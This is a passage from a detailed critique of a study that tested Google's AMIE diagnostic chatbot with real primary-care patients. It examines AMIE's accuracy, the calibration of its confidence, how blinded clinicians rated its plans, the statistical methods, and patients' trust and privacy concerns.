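The size of the bias is hard to estimate. PCPs had more information than AMIE, so they had plenty of reasons to disagree with it. If we leave out the 35 vulnerable cases, AMIE's list must have contained the final diagnosis in at least 53 of the other 63, or 84%. The bias may therefore have raised the full-list figure by a few percentage points, but probably not much more. It could have had a larger effect on the top-1 figure, since a PCP is most likely to adopt the diagnosis at the top of the list.

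Errors in the final diagnoses could also have lowered AMIE's measured accuracy. If AMIE was right, the PCP was wrong, and no test showed which was correct, the raters would have counted AMIE's answer as a miss.

One check would be to compare AMIE's accuracy between visits where the PCP had read its output and visits where the PCP had not, but Brodeur and colleagues do not report this. The comparison would have been rough, because PCPs said they had not read the output in only 16 of the visits for which they returned a survey. A stronger test would withhold AMIE's list of diagnoses from a random half of the PCPs until they had written down their own diagnosis.

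### No matching score for the PCPs

Brodeur and colleagues report no top-*k* accuracy for the PCPs, so the 90% figure can't show whether AMIE or the PCPs diagnosed the patients more accurately. In the study's only direct comparison, blinded clinical evaluators rated the general quality of both lists, and the ratings did not differ significantly.

The researchers had some of the data needed for a matching score. Their survey asked PCPs to list possible diagnoses in a numbered list of any length, and PCPs completed the survey for 60 of the 98 visits. The panel also extracted a differential diagnosis from each chart.

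But a top-*k* score for the PCPs would have been misleading without a better standard. In the 35 cases where the final diagnosis was the PCP's own presumptive diagnosis, the PCP would almost automatically have been right. Those cases alone would have given the PCPs a score of 36%. The PCPs would also have had the benefit of AMIE's transcript, while AMIE would probably have had the advantage of longer lists. A fairer comparison would use only the 46 cases with a confirming test, and lists of equal length that PCPs had written without seeing AMIE's.

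AMIE's top-1 accuracy against the final diagnosis was 56%. Hits Radio reported this under its headline as AMIE's suggestions having "matched the doctors in more than half of cases", which sounds like a comparison with the PCPs' opinions. That description is accurate only for the 35 presumptive cases, where the final diagnosis was the PCP's opinion.

### How the diagnosis changed during the chat

The researchers could use the saved versions of AMIE's list to examine whether asking more questions led to better diagnoses and whether increases in AMIE's confidence were justified.

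The researchers first divided the chats into 55 "successful" ones, in which the two physicians had judged the first diagnosis on AMIE's list to be correct, and 43 "unsuccessful" ones. "Unsuccessful" is a harsh label, because in 33 of those 43 chats the final diagnosis was further down the list, including 18 in which it was second or third.

For each turn of the conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted AMIE's current list of possible diagnoses and their probabilities. The same model, given the final diagnosis, then judged whether each entry was correct and gave the whole list a Bond/Graber score. The researchers tracked AMIE's confidence in its first entry and two measures that use all the probabilities.

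The first, entropy, measures how spread out the probabilities are. If AMIE gives the conditions on its list the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

If AMIE gives each of four conditions a 25% probability, the entropy is 2 bits, the highest possible for four options. If it moves to 85% for one condition and 5% for each of the others, the entropy falls to about 0.85 bits. Entropy measures only how certain AMIE appears to be, so it would be the same if the condition at 85% were wrong.

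The Brier score also takes account of the right answer. Brodeur and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the entries that Gemini had marked correct. If that total is *P*, the score for one chat at one turn is the squared error, (1 − *P*)². Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score sharply. AMIE would score 0.02 if it gave the correct condition a probability of 85%, but 0.90 if it gave it only 5%.

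AMIE's diagnosis lists were often accurate very early. After the first turn, they were already much more accurate in the successful chats than in the unsuccessful ones. In the successful chats, they improved as the conversation went on, while in the unsuccessful ones they were about as accurate at the end as at the start. Yet AMIE's confidence rose and its entropy tended to fall in both groups, and entropy did not differ significantly between them.

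Brodeur and colleagues compare this to psychologists' findings that expert doctors think of the right diagnosis earlier than novices do, and that doctors' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. They suggest that the unsuccessful chats may reflect premature closure, which is settling on a diagnosis before considering enough alternatives.

That may be true of some chats, but there are at least two other explanations. Some patients may have had conditions that a text chat could not identify, such as a rash that had to be seen or a problem that would show up only in a blood test. More questions would not have helped AMIE diagnose these patients, even if it had kept considering other diagnoses.

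The other explanation is that the researchers sorted the chats by how they ended. If a late question brought the right diagnosis to the top of the list, the chat counted as successful, so the unsuccessful group was bound to contain few chats with much improvement. The sorting also partly explains the early difference in accuracy, since patients with obvious problems are easier to diagnose at both the beginning and the end. To test for premature closure, the researchers could have chosen chats in which AMIE was wrong halfway through and asked physicians whether it could have asked a better next question.

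The rise in confidence is harder to excuse. If the answers were not helping AMIE find the right diagnosis, a well-calibrated system would have remained uncertain. Diagnoses it gave a probability of 80%, for example, would have been correct about 80% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the accuracy of AMIE's diagnoses at each turn, and it may have been lenient toward AMIE's wording because AMIE ran on the same model for half of the chats. Leniency could have raised the scores in both groups, but it is less likely to explain why only one group improved. The confidence results are less open to this bias because the grader only had to copy AMIE's probabilities. The researchers could have checked the grader by comparing its scores for the final lists with those of the two physicians, but they do not report doing so.

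From these results, Brodeur and colleagues conclude that showing physicians AMIE's reasoning is unlikely to improve their diagnoses. This goes further than the evidence. They found that the probabilities were uninformative, but the reasoning also contains arguments, and a PCP might notice that AMIE had relied on a misread date or ignored a symptom. The researchers withheld the reasoning from the PCPs, so they could not test whether it would have helped. A fluent argument for the wrong diagnosis might also have persuaded a PCP who would otherwise have doubted it.

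## Comparing AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians'

Brodeur and colleagues had the clinical evaluators rate AMIE's and the PCPs' diagnoses and management plans for the same 98 patients, without telling the evaluators whose work they were reading.

### Making AMIE's work and the PCPs' look alike

AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses and its plans were already on file. The three internists who determined the final diagnoses also extracted each PCP's suspected diagnoses and plans from the charts. Chart notes are often brief, and a PCP who considered four conditions but wrote down two would get credit for only two.

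AMIE's lists were usually longer than the PCPs', which could have revealed their source. The researchers therefore cut the longer list in each pair to the length of the shorter one. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite all the lists and plans in a standard format.

Every rewritten plan had two diagnostic steps, two treatment steps and two follow-up steps, each 10 to 20 words long. Gemini was prompted to make the text sound as if a chatbot had written it, even when a PCP had, without adding or removing any content.

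These instructions can conflict. If a PCP recommended only rest, Gemini had to turn that into two treatment steps without adding anything. If AMIE proposed five tests, Gemini had to fit them into two steps without dropping any.

The researchers checked a sample of the rewritten texts against the originals. They flagged one clinically significant addition and two such changes in 30 outputs from AMIE, and nothing in 30 outputs from PCPs. If the three flags were for different outputs, AMIE's error rate was 10%, though with such a small sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 26%. At 10%, the evaluators would have judged AMIE in about ten of the 98 cases partly on something it had not written.

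Brodeur and colleagues do not say whether these errors made AMIE look better or worse, or whether anyone corrected them before the rating. They say in one place that the audit covered 270 outputs, but their table of results covers only these 60.

### How the evaluators rated each case

Three of the eight clinical evaluators independently rated each case. They scored each differential diagnosis for quality and each plan for appropriateness, cost-effectiveness, practicality and safety, all from 1 to 5. They then compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans directly with the clinicians'. Google Research describes the evaluators as "a separate group", although some had also worked as AI supervisors.

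The researchers used the median, or middle, of the three evaluators' ratings, so a plan rated 3, 5 and 5 scored 5. This prevents one unusually harsh or generous evaluator from deciding the result. But a plan that one evaluator thought dangerous and two thought perfectly safe would get the highest safety score. The preprint does not report how often the evaluators disagreed this much.

Brodeur and colleagues compared the scores with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For each patient, the test subtracts the PCP's score from AMIE's. It drops the patients with no difference and ranks the rest by the size of the difference, ignoring the sign. Suppose four patients have differences of 0, −1, +2 and −3. The first drops out, and the others get ranks 1, 2 and 3. The ranks of the negative differences add up to 4, and the rank of the positive one is 2. If AMIE and the PCPs were equally good, the two totals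 should be similar in a large sample. The *p*-value is the probability of totals at least as uneven as those observed if there were no real difference.

The researchers ran this test five times, once for each criterion. A single test at the usual 5% threshold has a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The Bonferroni correction compensates by multiplying each *p*-value by five, the number of tests, and capping the result at 1.

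### The side-by-side comparison

| | PCP much better | PCP slightly better | Equal | AMIE slightly better | AMIE much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 9 | 9 | 67 | 11 | 2 |
| Management plan | 5 | 21 | 47 | 20 | 5 |

The evaluators preferred the PCP's diagnoses in 18 cases and AMIE's in 13, and rated the two equal in 67. They preferred the PCP's plans in 26 cases and AMIE's in 25, and rated the two equal in 47.

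AMIE's plans and the PCPs' were very close in quality, and their diagnoses were also close overall. But the PCP's list of diagnoses was much better in nine cases, and AMIE's in two. That difference is suggestive, though a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time.

Some of the "equal" results may reflect disagreement among the evaluators. If one evaluator preferred AMIE, another preferred the PCP and the third saw no difference, the median was "equal".

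### The separate scores

The PCPs got more top scores than AMIE on all five criteria. The table also shows how many of the 98 cases received a low score, meaning a median of 1 or 2.

| Criterion | Top score: AMIE | Top score: PCP | Low score: AMIE | Low score: PCP | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the differential diagnosis | 59 | 66 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Appropriateness of the plan | 64 | 74 | 4 | 0 | 0.1 |
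| Cost-effectiveness of the plan | 66 | 86 | 4 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Practicality of the plan | 73 | 91 | 2 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Safety of the plan | 86 | 87 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |

Of the five differences, only those in cost-effectiveness and practicality are statistically significant. According to Yesil, the journal version also reports the PCPs' advantage on these two measures. Yesil attributes this to peer review having "softened the narrative", but the March preprint had already reported the advantage.

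The result for appropriateness is closer to significance than it looks. The published *p*-values seem to include the Bonferroni correction, since a value of exactly 1.0 for safety would be surprising without it. If so, the uncorrected value for appropriateness was about 0.02, which would have been significant if the researchers had tested only that criterion. The correction is also stricter than necessary when criteria overlap, as these do, because an impractical plan is often also inappropriate. It seems more likely than not that the PCPs' plans really were somewhat more appropriate.

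The *p*-value of 1.0 for safety is weak evidence that the plans were equally safe, because few scores could have differed. AMIE missed the top score in 12 cases and the PCPs in 11, so the scores can have differed for at most 23 patients. Two AMIE plans scored low on safety. Each score was the median of three evaluators' ratings, so at least two evaluators must have given each of these plans a 1 or a 2. The researchers do not describe the two plans, but a clinic that wanted to use such plans would need to know what was wrong with them.

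Oddly, the evaluators had no overall preference between the plans, even though they scored the PCPs' higher on every criterion. They may have liked something about AMIE's plans that the four criteria did not cover, such as thoroughness. Or they may have thought that small differences in cost and convenience mattered little to a plan's overall quality.

The appropriateness scores also reverse those from the study of repeat visits with actors, where AMIE led the PCPs by 95% to 72% at the first visit. Liévin and colleagues counted the top two scores on a five-point scale as favorable. Counted the same way, the Boston figures are 83% for AMIE and 94% for the PCPs. The figures are only roughly comparable because the cases, raters and versions of AMIE were different, but the reversal fits the suspicion that typing had held the PCPs back in the simulation.

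### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

A test like Wilcoxon's checks whether the data are strong enough to reject the assumption that there is no difference. If they aren't, the difference may be tiny, or the study may have been too small to detect it.

A confidence interval shows which differences are still plausible. AMIE's plans got the top score for appropriateness in 65% of cases and the PCPs' in 76%, a difference of 10 percentage points before rounding. The usual formula for the 95% interval of a difference between two proportions is

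(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

With 98 cases on each side, AMIE could be anywhere from 23 points worse to 2 points better. For the quality of the differential diagnosis, the range is from 21 points worse to 6 points better, and for safety, from 10 points worse to 8 points better. These intervals are approximate because the formula treats AMIE's and the PCPs' scores as independent, although they are paired by case. Accounting for the pairing would narrow the intervals somewhat if cases that were hard for AMIE also tended to be hard for the PCPs.

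Showing that AMIE is about as good as a PCP requires a non-inferiority test. Before seeing the data, researchers set a margin, which is the largest acceptable shortfall. AMIE counts as non-inferior only if the whole confidence interval for the difference between AMIE and the PCPs is above that limit. With a margin of 10 points, AMIE would clearly fail on appropriateness and on the quality of the differential diagnosis. On safety, the lower end of the interval falls almost exactly on the limit. Failing the test would mean that the study could not rule out a shortfall of that size, but it would not show that AMIE was worse than the PCPs.

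Brodeur and colleagues set no margin for non-inferiority and do not claim it. They describe the result as "similar overall quality", which fairly describes the side-by-side ratings but is easy to misread as a finding of equality. Yesil correctly writes that the study "does not establish clinical equivalence".

How many patients would a proper test need? Suppose that AMIE and the PCPs are in fact equally safe, and that each gets the top score in 88% of cases. To have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority with a margin *d*, a trial needs roughly

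*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 / *d*²

patients. This gives about 170 for a margin of 10 points and about 660 for a margin of 5. A trial in which AMIE and a PCP assess the same patients, as in Boston, could manage with fewer if their scores tend to rise and fall together. A 5-point margin is still generous for safety, since it would allow AMIE's plans to fall short of the top score in one more case out of every 20.

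Liévin and colleagues call AMIE's plans "non-inferior" to those of the PCPs in their simulation. They base this mostly on McNemar's test, which, like Wilcoxon's, tests for a difference between paired results. If anything, the term understates the results where AMIE scored significantly higher, as it did on the overall appropriateness of the plan at all three visits. But the lack of a significant difference is not enough to show non-inferiority where the scores were only close.

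### Advantages on each side

Brodeur and colleagues say they aimed for a "fair" comparison by letting each side work in its natural setting, AMIE in a chat window and the PCP in a real appointment. They acknowledge that this favored the PCPs, who had the EHR, the physical examination and often AMIE's transcript. The PCPs also saw the patient up to five days after AMIE did, by which time a rash might have spread or a fever gone away.

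The transcript is the biggest problem in interpreting the comparison. A PCP who had read it could adopt AMIE's good suggestions and drop its bad ones. This should have made the PCPs' work look better than it would have without AMIE, and it probably also made the two lists more alike. Some of the 67 ties may be cases where the PCP agreed with AMIE's list. The ratings therefore can't measure how good the PCPs would have been on their own, and the PCPs' lead on cost and practicality might have been smaller if they had never seen the chat.

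Cutting the lists also worked against AMIE. In the invented case of the man with a cough, if the PCP's note mentioned only two conditions, the evaluators would see only AMIE's first two, and AMIE would get no credit for listing asthma fourth. In 20 of the 98 real cases, the final diagnosis was third or lower on AMIE's full list.

A long list can also be a fault, because it may worry the patient and lead to unnecessary tests. Cutting the lists hid this too, so the evaluators could not mark AMIE down for naming seven conditions when two would have been enough.

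The effect of the rewriting is harder to assess because it may have helped either side. It limited every plan to six steps, so a sprawling plan from AMIE would have looked tidier than it was. If that happened often, the real gap in practicality was larger than the measured one. But Gemini also turned the PCPs' notes into complete, polished recommendations, which may have made some look more carefully considered than they were. The limit of 20 words per step may also have hurt AMIE by leaving little room for detail, since precise treatment recommendations had been one of its main strengths with the actors.

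One instruction in Gemini's prompt suited AMIE's plans better than the PCPs'. It was to assume that the patient already had an in-person appointment with the PCP within the next week, and not to mention it. This was roughly true when AMIE wrote its plan, but the PCP wrote theirs at the appointment. If a PCP asked a patient to come back in a few days, Gemini might have treated this visit as the assumed appointment and left it out. The audit found no such omission in the 30 PCP outputs, so it was probably rare.

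The evaluators' background may have slightly favored the PCPs. Most of the evaluators worked at the same hospital, and they rated practicality by how easily the plan could be carried out "given the context of our health system". A local doctor knows which scans are quick to get and which specialists have long waiting lists. AMIE probably lacked this information. That is a weakness for a tool in this clinic, but a clinic could fix much of it by adding the information to AMIE's instructions.

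### Could the evaluators tell which was AMIE's?

After rating each pair, the evaluators had the option to guess which output was AMIE's. Brodeur and colleagues report that the evaluators guessed in 84% of cases and guessed correctly in "only 59%" of all cases. The researchers conclude that the blinding was robust and could serve as a model for future trials.

This is too generous, because the 59% is a share of all 98 cases, including those in which nobody guessed. The evaluators made about 82 guesses and got 58 right, or about 70%. Tossing a coin would have given about 41 correct guesses, and the probability of getting at least 58 that way is well below 1 in 1,000.

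The 59% is higher than expected from chance. With no guess in 16% of cases, random guessing would be correct in only about 42% of all cases, which is below the published confidence interval of 49% to 69%. The interval includes 50%, but that would be the chance rate only if there had been a guess in every case.

The evaluators could have worked out which diagnoses and plans were AMIE's. The same three physicians also rated the quality of AMIE's conversation with the patient, using a transcript that included the possible diagnoses AMIE had presented. Anyone who remembered those diagnoses could have recognized them in the comparison. The preprint does not say whether the researchers hid this part of the transcript or had the evaluators rate the diagnoses first. The plans may also have contained clues, since a recommendation that depends on an old scan or the feel of a swollen joint can't have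 come from AMIE.

Some correct guesses may not have depended on such clues. An evaluator who expects an AI to order too many tests will attribute the more expensive plan to AMIE and will often be right. In that case the rating led to the guess, so the imperfect blinding did not bias the rating.

If the evaluators did recognize AMIE's work, this could have biased them in either direction. They might have favored their fellow clinicians, or they might have favored AMIE because they co-wrote a paper about it. The researchers do not report whether the ratings differed between cases where the evaluators guessed correctly and the other cases. If AMIE's disadvantage on cost and practicality were about the same in both groups, bias would be an unlikely explanation for it.

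The blinding was still much better than none, since the evaluators guessed wrong or made no guess in about 40% of cases. A future trial could improve it by having one group of physicians rate the conversations and another rate the diagnoses and plans.

### Why AMIE's plans cost more and were less practical

Brodeur and colleagues mainly blame AMIE's limited information, which led it to consider more conditions and so to propose more tests. For example, a PCP can press on a sore knee and decide that an X-ray is unnecessary. AMIE can't examine the knee, so it may reasonably suggest the X-ray.

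The results from Liévin and colleagues partly support this explanation. In their simulation, AMIE and the PCPs had the same information about each patient. At the third visit, specialists found that AMIE had avoided inappropriate investigations in 88% of cases and the PCPs in 90%, not a significant difference. AMIE evidently doesn't always order more unnecessary tests than doctors do. But that version could consult clinical guidelines, which may have reduced the number of unnecessary tests it ordered, so the comparison doesn't confirm the explanation.

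Brodeur and colleagues also write that AMIE "requires further alignment" on cost and practicality, which suggests they don't expect better information to solve the whole problem. AMIE needs access to the EHR and physical exam results if the problem is missing information, but different instructions or training if it orders tests too readily. The researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving AMIE's transcripts to physicians who had never met the patients and asking them to write plans. If these plans were as expensive and impractical as AMIE's, the missing information would be the likely cause.

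The gaps are also smaller in practice than readers might assume from the *p*-values. The evaluators gave AMIE's plans a favorable score (4 or 5) for practicality in 92 of 98 cases, compared with all 98 for the PCPs' plans. For cost-effectiveness, the figures were 83 and 95. Most of AMIE's plans would therefore have been a reasonable starting point for a PCP, but about one in seven was not clearly worth its cost. If a clinic showed such plans to patients before their appointments, some would probably ask for the extra tests, and the PCP would have to use part of the visit to explain why they weren't needed.

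## Measuring conversation quality and patients' reactions

AMIE can use only what patients are willing to type, so it matters whether they find the chat tolerable and trust it with private details. Brodeur and colleagues had the clinical evaluators rate the transcripts, surveyed the patients three times and interviewed 20 of them.

### The questionnaires

Patients filled in one survey before the chat, another after it and a third after the appointment. About 90% of the 98 patients returned each survey. Most of the questions came from four existing instruments.

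| Instrument | Who used it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| General Attitudes towards AI Scale (GAAIS) | Patients, in all three surveys | Opinions about AI in general |
| General Medical Council Patient Questionnaire (GMCPQ) | Patients, after the chat | Politeness, listening, explanations, confidentiality, honesty |
| Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills (PACES) | Evaluators; patients answered four of the 14 questions | Taking a history, explaining, handling concerns, empathy |
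| Patient-Centered Communication Best Practices (PCCBP) | Evaluators; patients answered one of the three main questions | Building a relationship, gathering information, responding to emotions |

British doctors use the questionnaire from the General Medical Council, their regulator, to get feedback from their patients. PACES comes from an examination for British doctors training in internal medicine. PCCBP describes good habits, such as asking open-ended questions and letting the patient finish.

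Some GMCPQ questions suited a doctor better than AMIE. For example, patients had to rate how well AMIE provided or arranged treatment, which the researchers had instructed it to leave to the PCP. On four of the 11 questions, including this one, more than 20% of patients answered that they could not rate AMIE or that the question did not apply.

In the first survey, the attitude scale had nine statements, which patients rated from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Six were favorable: that AI can provide new opportunities in healthcare, can improve people's wellbeing, is impressive and is pleasant to use, and that the patient would like to use it regularly and would interact with it as a patient. The other three expressed concerns that hospitals use AI unethically, that it makes many errors and that it is dangerous.

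The last survey also had eight questions about the chat and the appointment, including whether patients had been spared from repeating unnecessary information and whether the visit had been more efficient than it would have been without AI. The preprint does not report the answers, which a clinic would probably find more useful than opinions about AI in general.

### High ratings from the physicians

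The evaluators gave most chats the top rating on almost every question. The table shows ten of the 17 questions, and each count is the median of three evaluators' ratings.

| What the evaluators rated | Top rating | Second-best | Middle | Unfavorable | No rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out the main complaint | 97 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checking for symptoms elsewhere in the body | 96 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
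| Asking about past illnesses | 83 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Asking about medicines | 81 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Asking about family history | 43 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 43 |
| Explaining accurately | 93 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Addressing the patient's concerns | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Showing empathy | 92 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Building a relationship | 85 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Responding to emotions | 87 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

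Family history was the weakest item. AMIE received the top rating in 78% of the 55 chats that were rated on it. Brodeur and colleagues write that in the other 43 chats, the evaluators found it acceptable to leave family history out. That is often reasonable, for example when a patient has a sprained ankle. But the evaluators had a single option for "cannot rate", "does not apply" and "doctor did not perform this", so choosing it did not necessarily mean that they approved of the omission.

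The ratings for medicines may matter more to a clinic, since a single medicine can explain a symptom, as in the invented case of the man with a cough. AMIE got a middle or unfavorable rating for medicines in four chats and no rating in another four. The PCP could usually find prescriptions in the EHR, but not over-the-counter medicines.

Ratings this close to the maximum can't show much about how to improve AMIE. A better chatbot could not have scored higher on addressing concerns. The scores may also not reflect real errors. Every chat got at least the second-best rating for accurate explanations, probably including the one in which AMIE described a past operation as a future one. The evaluators may not have counted a wrong date as part of an explanation, or may not have noticed it.

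The evaluators did not rate any conversations between PCPs and patients, so we don't know how a good doctor would have scored. The evaluators, who were co-authors of the paper, knew they were reading the AI's conversations because the questions referred to "the AI". Brodeur and colleagues nevertheless describe them as "blinded" when discussing these ratings.

Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the physicians were impressed partly because they know how often doctors interrupt patients and miss parts of the history. They also note that the ratings were higher than in the first AMIE study with actors, and take this as a sign that results with actors carry over to real patients. The higher ratings are weak evidence for that, because the underlying model had improved a great deal between the two studies.

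### Lower ratings from the patients

Most patients also rated the conversation favorably. They were especially positive about AMIE's politeness, listening, explanations and ability to put them at ease. But they gave lower ratings than the physicians on all four PACES questions that both groups answered, which covered addressing concerns, checking the patient's understanding, empathy and the patient's welfare.

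Brodeur and colleagues cite a review that found little correlation between patients' and physicians' ratings of the same medical conversations. This doesn't fully explain why patients gave lower average scores than physicians on every shared question, because two groups can disagree about which conversations were best and still give the same average score.

Part of the gap may be arithmetic. Suppose that each evaluator gives the top rating 80% of the time, independently of the others. The median is the top rating whenever at least two of the three evaluators choose it, which happens with probability

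0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90

If three physicians each gave the top rating 80% of the time, their combined rating would therefore be the top one about 90% of the time. Each patient's rating counted on its own, so the patients' results were not raised in this way.

The patients also took part in the conversations, while the physicians only read transcripts. A physician can see that AMIE wrote a sympathetic sentence, but only the patient knows whether it was comforting. The patient may also have struggled with the login or waited for slow replies, which a transcript doesn't clearly show. The patients' ratings are therefore the better measure of whether a conversation felt empathetic.

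The real patients' ratings also tended to be lower than actors' ratings in earlier studies. Brodeur and colleagues think this may reflect a basic limitation of testing chatbots on actors. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their more optimistic interpretation of the physicians' ratings. Both could be right if actors are a good test of how thoroughly AMIE takes a history but not of how patients feel about it.

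### Attitudes toward AI before and after the chat

Patients viewed AI more favorably after the chat than before. The researchers averaged each patient's answers on the attitude scale and used a Friedman test, which checks whether three or more measurements of the same people differ. They then compared the surveys two at a time with the Wilcoxon test. Attitudes improved significantly from before the chat to after it (*p* < 0.001), both on the statements about AI's usefulness and on the concerns.

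Scores barely changed between the end of the chat and the survey after the appointment (*p* = 0.86). Appointments took place within five days of the chat, so the improvement lasted for days, but we don't know whether it lasted for months. The analysis included only patients who completed all three surveys. Based on the return rates, there were between 71 and 88 of them.

The text of the preprint gives *p*-values for the improvement but not its size. A very small *p*-value does not imply a large change. Suppose that 80 patients completed the surveys. After the chat, 40 of them moved one step in AI's favor on a single statement, ten moved one step the other way, and 30 gave the same answers as before. Each step changes a patient's average over the nine statements by one-ninth of a point, so the average for the whole group rises by

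(40 − 10) × (1/9) / 80 ≈ 0.04

points on a five-point scale. Nobody would notice such a change in practice, yet the Wilcoxon test would give a *p*-value of about 0.00002.

The real improvement may have been much larger than this. But Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam write that the graph of the results shows concerns "remained near neutral", so the chat evidently did not leave most patients confident that AI is safe.

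Differences between the surveys may also have affected the comparison. As printed in the preprint, both later surveys had five more statements, all favorable to AI, below the original nine, such as that AI "looks out for what is important to me". Brodeur and colleagues write that they averaged "all individual scale items" in each survey. If they included the extra five, some of the change in the overall score could come from the different questions. This could not explain the improvement in concerns, because none of the added statements expressed a concern.

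### Doubts about privacy and honesty

After the chat, fewer than half of the patients agreed that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy. These were the only two GMCPQ questions without a majority of favorable answers. Yet Google's summary of the study says that patients' "trust in AI" increased.

Few patients actively distrusted AMIE, since less than 10% of answers to each GMCPQ question were unfavorable. If fewer than half were favorable and fewer than a tenth unfavorable, roughly 40% or more of the patients who gave a rating must have chosen the neutral option. These patients were mostly unsure, with good reason, because a chat window doesn't show where the text goes. The hospital removed identifying details before Google received the transcripts, but patients had to trust that it did. They might also hesitate to call a chat confidential when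 a supervisor is watching it and a PCP will get a copy.

The improvement in attitudes doesn't contradict these doubts because the questions covered different things. None of the nine original statements mentions trust, honesty or privacy. Someone could come away more impressed with AI and more willing to use it as a patient without knowing what Google does with medical data.

Patients answered the attitude scale before and after the chat, but they answered the questions about confidentiality and honesty only afterward. Those answers therefore cannot show whether trust in AMIE fell or rose from a very low level to one still below half.

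Brodeur and colleagues found that real patients were consistently less trusting than the actors in simulations, although their other ratings were broadly similar. The most likely reason is that the actors' symptoms are invented, so they don't risk exposing private information. Tests with actors are probably a poor guide to how much patients will worry about privacy.

Despite these doubts, a majority said they would be happy to use AMIE again. However, more than 20% of patients did not rate this question, and the researchers seem to have left them out when calculating majorities. If so, the majority could be just over half of those who rated it, or only about 40% of everyone who returned the survey.

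### Interviews with 20 patients

Of the 20 patients who agreed to an interview, 16 were women, 11 were White, three were Black or African American and two were Asian. Black patients made up a smaller share of this group than of the study as a whole (15% compared with 26%).

Apart from curiosity, patients joined mainly to organize their thoughts before a short appointment. Many were skeptical at first but warmed to AMIE during the chat. They liked that it asked for a detailed description, unlike the checklists that clinics usually send through the patient portal. They found its language plain and often described it as empathetic and human-like. Some found it easier to talk to than a clinician because they did not feel intimidated or rushed.

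The patients worried about the privacy of their data and how AMIE would handle complex or dangerous conditions. They thought it suitable for primary care but not for emergencies. They also wanted clearer information about how their data would be used and what safeguards were in place. These answers support the survey's finding on confidentiality and suggest that the problem was partly a lack of information.

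Patients also said that AMIE had improved their appointments by giving the PCP a record of the conversation and by increasing trust. These comments are weaker evidence than those about the chat itself, because some patients were interviewed before their appointment and could not yet know how it would go. The researchers had first scheduled the interviews for after the appointment, but began holding them straight after the chat because so many patients dropped out.

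The researchers analyzed notes from the interviews using reflexive thematic analysis, which involves reading the material closely and grouping it into themes. This is a good way to find out which concerns exist, but it doesn't show how common they are, and the preprint doesn't report how many of the 20 interviewees held each view.

### Reasons to discount the ratings

The study conditions probably made patients' reactions more favorable than they would be in routine use. The patients were paid volunteers, and they knew that a physician was watching, which Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the ratings. Patients may also not have wanted to disappoint the friendly research staff they had just spent a long time with.

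Patients filled in the second survey after the debrief with the supervisor, so a patient who was frightened by something on AMIE's list could have been reassured before rating the chat. The ratings therefore partly reflect the experience of talking to a doctor. Giving half the patients the survey before the debrief would have shown how much the debrief affected the ratings.

The wording of the second survey may also have encouraged patients to report a change. The survey reminded them that they had seen the same statements before the chat and asked for their opinion "after your experience". People who notice that researchers are measuring a change often guess which direction the researchers hope for.

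A control group would have helped with most of these problems. Some patients could instead have filled in an ordinary questionnaire, spoken with a physician by video and answered the same surveys. If their attitudes toward AI had improved just as much, AMIE could not be credited with the improvement among the patients who used it.

The analysis also excluded everyone who dropped out during the chat, so the results leave out some of the people likely to be least satisfied.

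Nearly all of these biases would raise the scores, so the patients' doubts about privacy and honesty are more convincing than their praise. Patients expressed those doubts despite the payment, the attention and the reassuring doctor.

### Is more trust a good outcome?

Brodeur and colleagues consider the improvement in attitudes encouraging. They cite research suggesting that patients' trust in medical AI comes from their relationships with human clinicians and grows with repeated use. If so, AMIE may have benefited from the hospital's reputation, and patients could trust a worse chatbot just as much if their hospital endorsed it.

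This is a real danger, because people are not good at judging medical advice from AI. Brodeur and colleagues cite *People overtrust AI-generated medical advice despite low accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that a clinic can't count on patients to catch an AI's mistakes. More trust is therefore a good outcome only if patients trust accurate advice more than inaccurate advice.

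A rough test using the Boston data would compare patients for whom AMIE's first suggestion was correct with those for whom it was wrong. If attitudes improved equally in both groups, patients were responding to something other than accuracy, such as AMIE's manner. The survey after the appointment would be especially informative, since by then some patients must have heard a different diagnosis from their PCP. Average scores did not fall in that survey, perhaps because patients ignored AMIE's mistakes, or because they reasonably saw its list as a set of possibilities, as AMIE had presented it. Brodeur and colleagues do not report results for the two groups separately.

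Another risk is that the attitude scale concerns AI in general. The patients had a good experience with a chatbot that a physician supervised, but at home they could ask their next question to an unsupervised one. The later surveys added a statement about planning to keep using AI for health questions, and a patient who agrees with it because of AMIE may be generalizing too far.

Patients' trust in AMIE's privacy is more clearly desirable than trust in its diagnoses. Seven of the 98 patients had a final diagnosis in the category of vaginal discharge and sexually transmitted infections, and a patient who isn't sure who will read the chat might leave out the detail that explains such symptoms. A clinic could reduce this problem by telling patients who receives the transcript and how long it is kept, if that information is reassuring. It has much less reason to make patients more confident in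 AMIE's diagnoses, because they are about to see a PCP and AMIE's first suggestion was often wrong.

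## Handing the interview to the clinician

AMIE's interview helps a clinic only if the PCP reads it before the visit and can tell its useful information from its mistakes. In Boston, research staff forwarded each chat by hand, and PCPs had to find time to read it during the working day.

### From the chat window to the PCP's inbox

AMIE ran outside the EHR, so a finished chat did not appear in the patient's chart. Hospital staff saved the transcript in secure cloud storage, then emailed it to the PCP with AMIE's summary.

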